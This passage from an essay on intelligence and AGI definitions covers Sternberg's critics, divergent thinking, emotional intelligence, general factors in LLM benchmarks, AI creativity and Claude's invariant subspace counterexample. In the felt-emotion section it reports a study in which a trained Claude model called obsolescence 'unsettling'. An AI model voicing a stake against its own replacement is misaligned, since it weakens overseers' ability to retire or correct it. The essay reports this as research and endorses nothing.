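Critics had already attacked the theory on other grounds. Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, examined the claim that practical intelligence is a general ability distinct from *g* and predicts success at least as well. She argued that the claim rested on selective reporting and a small set of poorly documented studies in five occupations. In the same year, Nathan Brody reanalysed Sternberg's data and concluded that the three abilities were related to one another and to *g*, and that *g* might explain much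 of the test's power to predict achievement. Koke and Vernon (2003), in *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (STAT) as a measure of academic achievement*, also cited 1996 data that seemed to contradict Sternberg's claim that the test does not measure general intelligence.

Riot IQ, a test publisher's website, draws on a book by the psychologist Russell Warne and adds that Sternberg often studied unusually able groups, which can hide *g*. Height matters a lot in basketball, but it may barely correlate with skill among professional players because nearly all of them are tall. The objection does not apply well to the Rainbow Project, where SAT scores were only slightly above the national average and more spread out than usual. Riot IQ also argues that clever people with poor practical skills are not evidence of a second intelligence, because *g* correlates imperfectly with everything else,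 and motivation and personality also matter.

Sternberg replied to Gottfredson in print, and some of his later work also answers the critics. He presents his measures as a supplement to conventional tests, which he accepts are useful predictors. *Practical intelligence and tacit knowledge* (2006), which he co-wrote, reports that tests of tacit knowledge (what people pick up on the job without being taught) have generally been only weakly related to other measures of intelligence. It concedes that tests tied to one occupation may hide how general practical intelligence is. Sternberg can also argue that some correlation is expected, because in his theory all three abilities use the same mental processes. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to distinguish from one with a general factor.

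The numbers that Chooi and colleagues published are less one-sided than their title. They compared statistical models by a score called AIC, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity, so lower is better:

| Model of the test scores | AIC |
|---|---|
| One general factor | 915.5 |
| Three correlated abilities | 890.0 |
| General factor, modified | 817.3 |

A single general factor fitted the data worse than Sternberg's three abilities. It fitted better only after modifications that added five parameters, and AIC doesn't fully correct for the advantage a model gains this way. The three abilities accounted for 22% of the variance in college grades and the modified general factor for 14%, but three predictors have more chances to fit than one, and only 126 students supplied college grades. On this evidence, the three abilities overlap heavily when measured by multiple-choice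 tests, though they may be partly distinct.

Sternberg's later Kaleidoscope Project used essays instead of multiple-choice questions. Applicants to Tufts University could write one on a topic such as "Confessions of a Middle-School Bully", and admissions officers rated it for creativity, practical thinking or wisdom. These ratings correlated weakly with a rating based on SAT scores and school grades, and moderately with a rating of leadership and activities outside class. Applicants chose whether to write and what to write about, so the correlations may not hold for everyone, but they are much lower than 0.60.

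### Intelligence and divergent thinking

Research on divergent thinking is more extensive and less partisan. In *Can Only Intelligent People Be Creative?* (2005), Kyung Hee Kim combined 21 studies with about 46,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.17 between IQ and scores on creativity tests, most of which measured divergent thinking. In *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (2021), Gerwig and colleagues analyzed 849 correlations from 112 studies and found an average of 0.25, an increase they attributed mainly to correcting for unreliable tests. The correlation was between 0.31 and 0.37 when researchers ran the session like a test, told people to be creative and scored originality instead of counting ideas.

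A correlation of 0.25 means that intelligence accounts for about 6% of the variance in divergent thinking. If both abilities follow a bell curve, someone whose intelligence is two standard deviations above the mean is in roughly the top 2% of people for intelligence, but our best guess is that she is at about the 69th percentile for divergent thinking. There is about a 30% chance that she is below average at it. Divergent thinking is only part of the creative process, and these figures don't directly measure the ability to write good novels.

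The threshold hypothesis might explain why the correlation is so low. It holds that intelligence helps creativity only up to a point, usually put at an IQ of 120, so a sample with many people above that point would have a weak correlation overall. Kim found no support for it. Jauk and colleagues (2013) objected that nobody had a good reason to fix the threshold at 120, so they used a statistical procedure to estimate it from the data of 297 people. They found a threshold near an IQ of 85 for the number of ideas, near 100 for producing two original ideas and near 120 for a stricter measure of originality. They found no threshold for creative achievement in real life.

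The threshold hypothesis currently looks doubtful, partly because the threshold changes with the measure used. Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, applied three methods to two samples of more than 400 people each, found no threshold with any of them, and recommended abandoning the idea. Some level of intelligence may still be necessary for creative work without being enough for it, which is a weaker claim.

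### Emotional intelligence as a broad ability

Emotional skill seems closer to *g*. In *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (2014), MacCann and colleagues tested whether emotional intelligence is one of the broad abilities in the CHC model. They gave 688 college and community college students 15 conventional tests covering five broad abilities, and six tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. A model with emotional intelligence as one broad ability under *g* fitted the data acceptably. Emotional intelligence loaded 0.80 on *g*, so the two shared about 64% of their variance.

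The figure of 0.80 is a relation between underlying factors, after the model has removed measurement error and whatever is specific to each test. If that relation holds, someone two standard deviations above the mean on *g* would have an expected emotional intelligence at about the 95th percentile, and almost no chance of being below average. Actual test scores agree much less closely, so they cannot support such a confident prediction about one person.

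There are several objections to counting emotional intelligence as a distinct mental ability. A model with three separate emotional abilities, and no single emotional intelligence above them, also fitted the data adequately. All six emotional tests came from one battery, the MSCEIT, so their scores might correlate partly because the tests share a style, as happened with the Rainbow multiple-choice tests. The MSCEIT also has no indisputable answer key. Its publishers score a response by how closely it matches the choices of experts or the general public, which could reward conventional opinions.

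More seriously, the tests mostly measure whether people know what a good response would be. A student may correctly choose "listen before offering advice" from a list and then interrupt a grieving friend. Knowing the answer is part of emotional skill, and probably the part most closely related to vocabulary and reasoning. The figure of 0.80 may therefore overstate how closely analytical ability is related to kindness or tact in practice. It also covers only emotional skill, not felt emotion.

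### A general factor in language models

Researchers have recently applied the same methods to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and their scores. Many were near copies of one another, which would have inflated the correlations, so Ilić and Gignac removed models whose scores or names were too similar. This left 591 models.

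Ilić and Gignac chose 12 tests to represent four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. The correlations were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% for people. The four expected abilities did not appear. Apart from the general factor, they found only one group, which combined knowledge with reading.

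Part of the difference from humans comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired or upset, so its scores are very reliable, and reliable scores correlate more strongly. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also fairly similar. None involved pictures, and some that supposedly measured different abilities came from the same set of elementary mathematics questions. None required a story or an original idea, or was designed to measure emotional skill.

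The models also differed greatly in size, and larger ones tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. Size may link different abilities in the way age links shoe size and vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15, which go together only because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

Krakauer looked at changes over time. He collected scores for 39 well-known models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough data for robust comparisons, and all 28 correlations among them were positive, averaging 0.82. He then used principal component analysis on smaller groups of models with complete scores:

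| Models | Number of models | Benchmarks | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Removing the trend matters because newer models are better at nearly everything. The first component was still large afterwards, so progress over time does not explain all of it. The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the decline from 92% to 77%, and then to 64%. He attributes it to companies abandoning a common recipe of training larger models on more text for different specialisations, such as long chains of reasoning and tool use.

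The 64% is very weak evidence, as Krakauer largely admits, because it comes from four models. When he shuffled the scores of seven models on the same four benchmarks to remove any real relationship between them, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle out of twenty. Chance would produce such a figure more often with four models. He also found hints of a second factor separating difficult reasoning from recall, but could not confirm it.

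The drop from 92% to 77% is better supported, although seven models in each period is still very few. Specialisation may have caused it, but so may the rise in the average score from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models are near the top of a test, their scores differ less, which usually lowers correlations, as in the basketball example.

Krakauer also reports that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative once he removed the first component, and interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. I doubt this result shows much. If you subtract the average of five scores from each of them, the remainders must add up to zero, so some must be negative when others are positive. Krakauer's component was almost a plain average of the five benchmarks. For five equally variable scores, this arithmetic alone produces an average correlation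 of −0.25, and he found −0.24. The remaining positive correlations are more informative, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and between school arithmetic and writing code.

Both studies suggest that, at least up to 2025, language models' scores shared a strong general factor on the kinds of test their developers usually report. Ilić and Gignac hesitate to call this factor intelligence. They leave open whether it instead reflects "artificial general achievement", since a model that has read most of the internet might do well on many exams because it has learned a great deal.

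Their paper also describes a proposal by Gignac and Eva Szodorai to define AGI by the positive manifold alone, regardless of how well the systems perform. Under that definition, a group of quite weak models could display AGI. But, as with *g* in people, the correlations describe differences within a group, so we can't use the definition to judge whether any single machine is general.

### Predicting a machine's creativity or emotional skill

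Researchers estimated these figures from people, so they may not apply to machines. A system with excellent reasoning scores won't necessarily have good emotional skill or slightly better than average divergent thinking. For example, someone who can multiply 317 by 913 in her head is probably good at many other things, because arithmetic is a strong indicator of *g* in people, but we can't infer the same about a pocket calculator.

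The general factor in language models is a better starting point because it comes from machines, but neither study included tasks such as original writing or consoling someone. Until researchers add such tasks, we can't know how strongly they would load on that factor. Even existing benchmarks don't always correlate strongly with each other. Across the few models with both scores, Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a difficult test of general knowledge.

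Developers can also change the correlations between abilities, whereas nobody designs a human population. A company can spend a year training its models on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and do nothing to improve their fiction. If every company did this, mathematical and fiction-writing ability might still be correlated across models, because larger companies' models would be better at both. We could then infer little from the correlation about how another year of mathematical training would affect the models' fiction.

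To predict reliably a model's creativity or emotional skill from its analytical ability, researchers would need to test many models on reasoning, original work and emotional skill, control for size and release date, and then check whether the result holds for models trained in a new way. It would usually be easier to test a particular machine's creativity directly, for example by asking it to write a story.

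## Why is creativity often left out of the definition?

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework does not test creativity by asking a system for a story, or for any other creative work. Burnell and colleagues explain why in a short passage that contains four reasons:

- Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what creativity is and how to measure it.
- A creative product has to be good as well as new. Opinions about what is good are highly subjective and vary from one field to another, especially when the product has entirely new features.
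- Being new and good may simply be a general feature of intelligent behaviour, which would make creativity hard to isolate.
- Testers can still measure the mental processes involved in creativity, and the framework already includes cognitive flexibility, knowledge of the world and problem solving.

The earliest definitions of AGI left out creativity without explaining why. Burnell and colleagues give a short explanation, and they still list creativity among the characteristics that a full understanding of an AI system would have to cover.

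### Rival ideas of creativity

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished two meanings of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for "historical") if nobody has had it before. If a schoolgirl works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because people have known this for thousands of years.

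Boden described three ways of arriving at new ideas:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a Western with robot cowboys.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted style or set of rules, as when a composer writes another fugue.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that made no sense before. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found that other consistent geometries were possible.

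Under this scheme, the chess engine Stockfish is creative when it finds a winning move nobody has played, but only in the exploratory way. The boundaries are not very firm, because they depend on which rules are meant. A sonnet without rhymes, for example, breaks the rules of the sonnet but is ordinary as a poem.

*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) suggests that modern AI would make Boden revisit the scheme, since transformational creativity is supposed to be rare and take effort, while AI produces work quickly and in bulk. It also describes convenient reasoning in which people classify what AI does as sophisticated search, conclude that it isn't really creative, and feel reassured about their own position. This is a fair warning about motives, but the classification may still be correct.

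Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci took a different approach in 2001, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They began from Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. A machine passes their Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. It does so through a process it can repeat, so the output is not the result of a hardware fault.
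3. Someone with the designer's knowledge and resources cannot explain how the machine produced the output from its design, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci's story-writing program, BRUTUS, fails the test because they can explain its stories by pointing to what they put into it. That seems right, but the test depends on what the designer doesn't know and sets no standard for the output. Engineers who train a language model usually can't explain how a sentence arises from its billions of internal numbers, so the model might pass with a dull limerick. If researchers later learned to trace the process, the model would fail with the same limerick, although neither had changed. We would not normally say that a poet stopped being creative because a neuroscientist worked out how her brain produced a poem.

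Researchers therefore mean different things by creativity, and a tester who measures one of them can't claim to have measured the others, but this is a weak reason to leave them all out. Burnell and colleagues admit that many debates about human cognition remain unsettled, and say they wanted a practical framework rather than a definitive account. They accept this imprecision for reasoning and metacognition, and could accept it for creativity too. They could start from the list by Anna Jordanous and Bill Keller, who extracted 694 words associated with creativity from studies spanning 60 years and grouped them into 14 components, such as dealing with uncertainty and independence.

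### Judging whether a creative work is good

Psychologists have usually dealt with subjectivity by having several people judge the same work. According to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), researchers have traditionally asked at least two experts to rate originality on a numerical scale and checked how well the experts agreed.

Judges can disagree a lot individually and still give a fairly stable verdict as a group. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at $r$, the average rating of $k$ judges has a reliability of

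$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Reliability here means the correlation we would expect between the average ratings of two such panels. Suppose judges of short stories agree weakly, with $r = 0.3$. A single judge then has a reliability of 0.30, while a panel of five has 0.68, ten have 0.81 and twenty have 0.90. Burnell and colleagues could therefore compare a system's stories with people's, as they propose to do for other tasks. They could mix its stories with those of a few hundred adults and have a panel rate them all without knowing who wrote which. This would cost more than marking a mathematics test, but the method is well understood.

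A larger panel doesn't correct a prejudice that its members share. In 1863 the jury of the Paris Salon, the official French art exhibition, rejected Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, now one of the most famous paintings of its century. Adding jurors with the same training would only have made rejection more likely. Burnell and colleagues are therefore right that quality is hardest to judge when a work has entirely new features, which is also when we most want to know whether it is good.

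Using language models as judges would be cheaper, but they don't judge quite as people do. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) asked models how important various standards were for judging creativity, and compared their answers with people's. The largest difference concerned the context of an idea. The study also collected 1,103 ideas from 293 people on three creativity tasks, to compare models' ratings with people's. Because models and people judge differently, a developer who trained a model to get high ratings from another model might end up with stories that suit a machine's standards better than a reader's.

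Subjectivity also varies by field. Part of a mathematical proof's quality is objective, because the proof is either correct or not, but the rest is more subjective. Adding two large numbers that nobody has added before produces a new and correct theorem, but no journal would publish it. A theorem also has to be interesting, and *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) describes mathematical "interestingness" as very hard to spot and "impossible to define", especially for new ideas.

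The subjectivity of judging creative work is a good reason to expect wide margins of error, and perhaps to keep those ratings out of a single total. It is a less convincing reason to leave creativity untested, because the framework by Burnell and colleagues includes a similarly subjective ability, responding appropriately in social situations. People can disagree about what is appropriate at a funeral as easily as about the quality of a poem.

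### Creativity as problem solving

The suggestion that being new and good is just a feature of intelligent behaviour has a long history in AI. Newell, Shaw and Simon, who designed the General Problem Solver, argued in *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1958) that creative thinking is a special kind of problem solving. They called problem solving creative to the extent that it met one or more of these conditions:

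- The result is new and valuable, either to the thinker or to the culture.
- The thinker has to change or reject ideas that people had accepted.
- The work takes strong motivation and persistence.
- The problem is vague at first, so that part of the job is to formulate it.

On this account, creativity requires no special faculty that only artists and geniuses have. The account also suggests that a machine that solves problems well enough will eventually be creative, so a definition of AGI doesn't need to mention creativity separately.

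The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because even if creative thinking is a kind of problem solving, a test of other kinds could miss it. Sprinting and marathon running are both kinds of running, but a 100-metre race is a poor way to choose a marathon team. Intelligent behaviour also doesn't have to be novel. Multiplying 317 by 913 correctly takes intelligence, for example, but originality wouldn't improve the answer.

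The vague problem is the most awkward of the four conditions for AI researchers. A person had to give the General Problem Solver its goal and permitted moves, so the program never had to formulate a problem itself. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that the field still works this way. He says AI has succeeded on well-structured problems, which have a known starting point, a set of allowed moves and a definite way to check the answer. Many everyday and political problems have none of these. To protect Venice from flooding, for example, somebody must first decide whether to raise the city, put barriers at the entrance to the lagoon or concentrate on reducing carbon emissions, and even afterwards it may be unclear whether the decision was right.

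Roitblat's other example is a smaller puzzle. A draughtboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes will cover it if each domino covers two squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? One could try every arrangement, though even the full board has more than 12 million. Or one could notice that the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining squares.

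Searching through arrangements answers the question for one board, while thinking about colours answers it for boards of many sizes. The search also gives no sense of progress, because someone who has neatly placed 30 dominoes is no closer to thinking about colours. Roitblat calls such puzzles insight problems. He accepts that language models can report the solution to this one, which is widely available online, but wrote in 2025 that they could not solve insight problems with no known answer.

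He also thinks people get too little credit for AI's successes. He says people provide the training data, design the network, choose the problem and write the prompt, while the machine only adjusts its internal numbers during training. He mentions a study that compared doctors with a "standalone" language model at diagnosis. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, so he argues that the intelligence came partly from whoever wrote it.

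The point about the prompt is a good one, but the list describes how people build a model and leaves out what the model does afterwards, when it works through a question its builders may never have seen. We would still give a mathematician credit for her proof, even though one could make a similar list of her parents, her teachers, her textbooks and whoever first posed the problem.

Roitblat argues more generally that a program's success doesn't show how it succeeded. A program that gives the right answer about the dominoes may have noticed the colours, checked every arrangement or copied the answer from a website. Copying is at least ruled out when nobody has solved the problem before, and by the end of 2026 language models had solved some problems of this kind.

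### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its language model Claude, that settled a question mathematicians had worked on for decades. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains the problem and its history.

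The problem concerns operators on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles much like those of ordinary space. Each point can be written as an endless sequence of numbers, and an operator turns each sequence into another. A simple example moves every number one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front. It turns any sequence that begins with 0 into another that begins with 0, so these sequences form an invariant subspace, a smaller space that the operator never moves anything out of. The question was whether every operator of a standard kind (bounded and linear) has a closed invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, the zero point alone and the whole space.

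In finite-dimensional complex spaces with more than one dimension, the answer is yes. Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved in 1954 that it is also yes for "compact" operators on a Hilbert space, the ones most like finite-dimensional operators, and Victor Lomonosov extended this in 1973. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no such subspace, but on Banach spaces, which are more general. For Hilbert spaces, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew it when a gap appeared. Enflo published another claimed proof that the answer is yes in 2023.

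Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no invariant subspace. It built the operator as the limit of simpler ones, each based on a larger finite block. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that Claude had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI while working on the proof. OpenAI had solved an easier problem, about subspaces that must also stay fixed under every operator that commutes with the original one (two operators commute if the order in which you apply them makes no difference). OpenAI kept its blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. Claude could not do the same, because such a projection gives the operator an invariant subspace. Instead, it joined copies of the same block through small disturbances. It had the proof on 14 November, nine days after reading OpenAI's construction.

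Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and helped Claude improve the writing. Anthropic also published a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three proof checkers accepted the result in an independent check, and confirms that the formal statement covers Hilbert spaces, not only Banach spaces.

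Whether this was creative depends on the sense of the word.

| Sense of creativity | Does the result meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New and valuable | Yes | Nobody had found such an operator, and it settled a famous question |
| Surprising | Partly | Experts had announced proofs of the opposite, but the Banach-space examples suggested that a no was possible |
| Combinational | Yes | Claude joined ideas from OpenAI's construction to a new way of linking the blocks |
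| Exploratory | Yes | It found something new within the existing theory of operators |
| Transformational | Probably not | It is a new operator, but not a new kind of mathematical object |
| Rejecting an accepted idea | Partly | Claude had to replace the device that kept OpenAI's blocks apart |
| Formulating a vague problem | No | Mathematicians had already stated the question exactly |
| Lovelace Test | Probably | Researchers can follow the proof, but probably can't explain how the model came to think of it |
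| Divergent thinking | Unknown | A finished proof doesn't show how many different ideas came before it |

Roitblat's prediction has not held up. The question about invariant subspaces had no known answer. Trying one operator after another would never have settled it, because there are infinitely many operators and it is hard to prove that even one has no invariant subspace. His distinction between kinds of problem still holds, since this problem had an exact statement and a definite way to check the answer.

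An earlier result came from a slightly vaguer request. In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, a non-mathematician at Anthropic, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved, and left the mathematical choices to the model. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude did not prove this, but over two sessions it raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, largely by combining ideas from existing papers. Claude seems to have chosen a worthwhile target within reach, which is a modest form of problem formulation. The result is also a clear example of combinational creativity producing something nontrivial.

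*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that more computing power can only help recombination to search a familiar type of object more thoroughly, and will not produce a new type. The paper presents this as a bet that would be lost if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved useful. Claude's operator doesn't settle the bet, because mathematicians had been studying operators for over a century. But requiring a new category of object would set an extremely high standard for a definition of AGI. Very few mathematicians ever introduce an important new kind of object, and most other people never try, so a machine could match a typical adult, or even a typical professor, without doing so.

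Choosing a good question is a more reasonable requirement, because scientists do it all the time. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes recognising which questions matter as the core of research. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a project that tests AI systems on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published. According to the paper, finding conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things, but the organisers test proofs because they have no concrete proposal for measuring the rest.

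Creativity could be tested by seeing whether a system can rediscover a known idea. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* tried to recreate historical conditions by giving a system data about polyhedra (solid shapes with flat faces) and no mathematical knowledge beyond linear algebra. A system that arrives at a known concept this way has been P-creative, and testers don't have to guess whether the concept is any good. However, the answer must be kept out of the system's training data, which is practical for a small specialised program but hardly for a language model trained on most of the internet. A good concept that people have not thought of would also earn no credit.

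These successes in mathematics are weak evidence that models can be creative in more open-ended work, such as stories or paintings, especially because companies can train models on problems with checkable answers.

### Whether measuring the parts is enough

Burnell and colleagues could leave creative work itself out of their tests if good scores on the parts of creativity guaranteed that the work would be good. Researchers have studied divergent thinking more than any other part in language models, though the early results are now mainly of historical interest. Tang and Kejriwal (2024), in *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, reviewed studies of models up to about GPT-4 and concluded that the models were good at language tasks such as storytelling but struggled with divergent thinking that required real-world context.

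Much of the later research uses the Divergent Association Task, in which a person names ten nouns that are as different as possible. A program uses the way people use the words in ordinary text to estimate how far apart they are in meaning, then averages the distances. "Cat, parliament, rust" would score much higher than "cat, dog, horse". The test is quick and needs no judges, so it suits very large comparisons.

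Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, summarise several comparisons of creativity in people and language models. The largest covered 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses, and people did slightly better on average. Other researchers found that models beat the average person but not the most creative groups. Some earlier comparisons favoured the models more clearly. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* attributes such contradictions mainly to differences in method.

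Even a clear win would be hard to interpret. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do very well without any process we would call creative. The task also measures only the distances between words in the same list. In one of the studies that Patel and colleagues cite, the word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' sets of answers. A list containing "ocean" can still get an excellent score, but the lists aren't original if a thousand people ask for ten unusual words and get nearly the same ten.

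Patel and colleagues tested whether this sameness is getting worse. They gave 68 models, released between March 2023 and July 2026, the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of common objects such as a shoe or a hammer. They used ten objects, and added 100 open-ended requests based on what real users ask for. A program converted each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two responses $x$ and $y$ was

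$$d = 1 - \cos(x, y)$$

This is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Patel and colleagues divided the models into nine groups by release date, and within each group compared only models from different companies.

| | Earliest models | Latest models | Average change per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.014 |
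| Open-ended requests | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.002 |

The decline on the Alternate Uses Task is fairly large, even though the instructions asked for uses as original and unexpected as possible. The decline on ordinary requests is small. To check that neither result depended on a few companies with many models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time choosing one model per company in each group. The distance fell every time on both sets of prompts.

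They infer that models are becoming less creative at open-ended tasks, but their measurements don't support a claim that strong, because two models can also become more alike when both stop making silly suggestions. The program also converted each list of uses as a whole, so newer models may look similar partly because their lists have similar length and layout. Patel and colleagues recommend checking for this. No people took the tests, so we can't tell how the distances compare with those between people. The study is still good evidence that the models' answers have become more alike.

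People who use AI for help may carry its sameness into their own work. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which some writers could see story ideas from an AI and others worked alone. Judges found the AI-assisted stories more creative and better written, but those stories were also more similar to one another. If ten people each asked the same model for an idea about the sea, they might all get a lonely lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle. Each story might be better than its writer would have managed alone, but an editor who received all ten would be disappointed by how similar they were.

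It isn't clear that this should count against any one system. If two people independently think of the same plot, neither is less P-creative because of the other. But if a model used by millions of people gives them all the same plot, the plot soon stops being new and fails the novelty half of the usual definition of creativity. A tester who follows Burnell and colleagues' procedure, which compares each system with a sample of people on separate tasks, could easily miss this repetition, because the system might still score well on knowledge, problem solving and even producing varied ideas within one answer.

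Measuring the parts is therefore not enough. Burnell and colleagues accept a similar argument for problem solving and social cognition. They test both in addition to the basic faculties, because those faculties interact and a tester has to see how well a system combines them. Writing a good story also combines knowledge, planning, flexible thinking and some idea of what readers will feel, so by the same reasoning creative production could be a third combined faculty.

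### Leaving creativity out of a test or out of a definition

Of the four reasons, only the subjectivity of quality still has much force, and it applies to tests rather than definitions. Legg and Hutter told their critics that a definition doesn't have to be a test, and that reply works here too. Someone can define AGI as matching people at a wide range of mental tasks, including creative ones, and admit that the creative ones are expensive to score and that the results will be rough.

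A better argument for a narrower definition, which Burnell and colleagues don't make, is that some users may need to know only how well a system reasons. A company deciding whether to let a system run a chemical plant, for example, may not care whether it can write a novel. The company could reasonably use a definition that covers only analytical ability, as long as it didn't then say the system matched human intelligence in general. The practical solution for anyone who wants to make that broader claim is to publish a panel's ratings of the system's original work alongside its other scores, with separate figures for fields such as fiction and scientific research and a note of how much the judges disagreed.

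## Why is emotion often left out of the definition?

People leave emotion out of definitions of AGI for different reasons, depending on what they mean by emotion. Nobody knows how to test for felt emotion, and it may not affect what a machine can do. Definitions often do include emotional skill, but under the heading of social ability or reasoning, where testers can easily neglect it. Most definitions leave out emotion as a control process because they specify results rather than the means of achieving them.

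The case for leaving feelings out of the definition is strong. The other two omissions are harder to defend. Herbert Simon, who helped design the General Problem Solver, made one of the best-known arguments against them.

### Felt emotion

Geoffrey Jefferson required a machine to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, but a reader can't check this from the sonnet alone. Suppose two machines console a widower in the same words, and one feels sorrow and the other feels nothing. Any test of their writing will score them the same.

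Asking a language model about its feelings is especially unreliable, because training changes the answer. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They asked each version how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would withdraw it. The earlier version answered that it had no strong fear of being shut down. The later one answered that, if it had anything like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Training might have given the model a new feeling, but it might equally have just taught it to answer differently.

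Some researchers assume that AI systems have no emotions to find. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* that these systems "lack subjective experience", and conclude that testers should measure what the systems can observably do. That conclusion doesn't need such a strong premise, because it would be just as reasonable if models had experiences that nobody could measure.

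Emotion is also left out because feeling may not affect performance. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) distinguish cognitive empathy (reasoning accurately about emotions) from affective empathy (feeling with someone). They argue that many uses of AI don't require affective empathy, since a chatbot can help people feel heard whether or not it feels anything.

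A definition of general intelligence based on performance already counts any effect that feeling has on ability. For example, feeling may help people console each other, and a machine without it may be worse at this. If so, the machine would get a lower score for consoling people. If feeling makes no difference to the machine's performance, leaving it out doesn't make the definition a worse measure of ability. We do learn less from such a definition about whether we could harm the machine, but we couldn't settle that with any score for ability.

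### Emotional skill as a kind of reasoning

Hendrycks and colleagues put theory of mind under reasoning, and Burnell and colleagues put most emotional skill under social cognition. This makes sense if emotional skill is mainly working out what people feel and what would help them. Results from written tests fit that view fairly well.

Schlegel and colleagues gave five emotional intelligence tests to six language models in December 2024 and January 2025, and compared the results with the average human scores from the studies that originally validated the tests. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations.

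| Test | What the test-taker does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Chooses the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | Works out what someone probably feels, or what caused a feeling | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Identifies a pair of emotions from a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | Chooses helpful thoughts after a setback of one's own | 86% | 56% |
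| GECo Management | Chooses how to treat an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81% and the people averaged 56%. In one STEU question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

The models may have seen some of the questions in training, because the items of the first three tests are online. But the models also did very well on the GECo Regulation items, which are probably harder to find because they are protected by copyright. The human sample is a bigger limitation. Most of the people were university students, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would do against counselors or adults in general.

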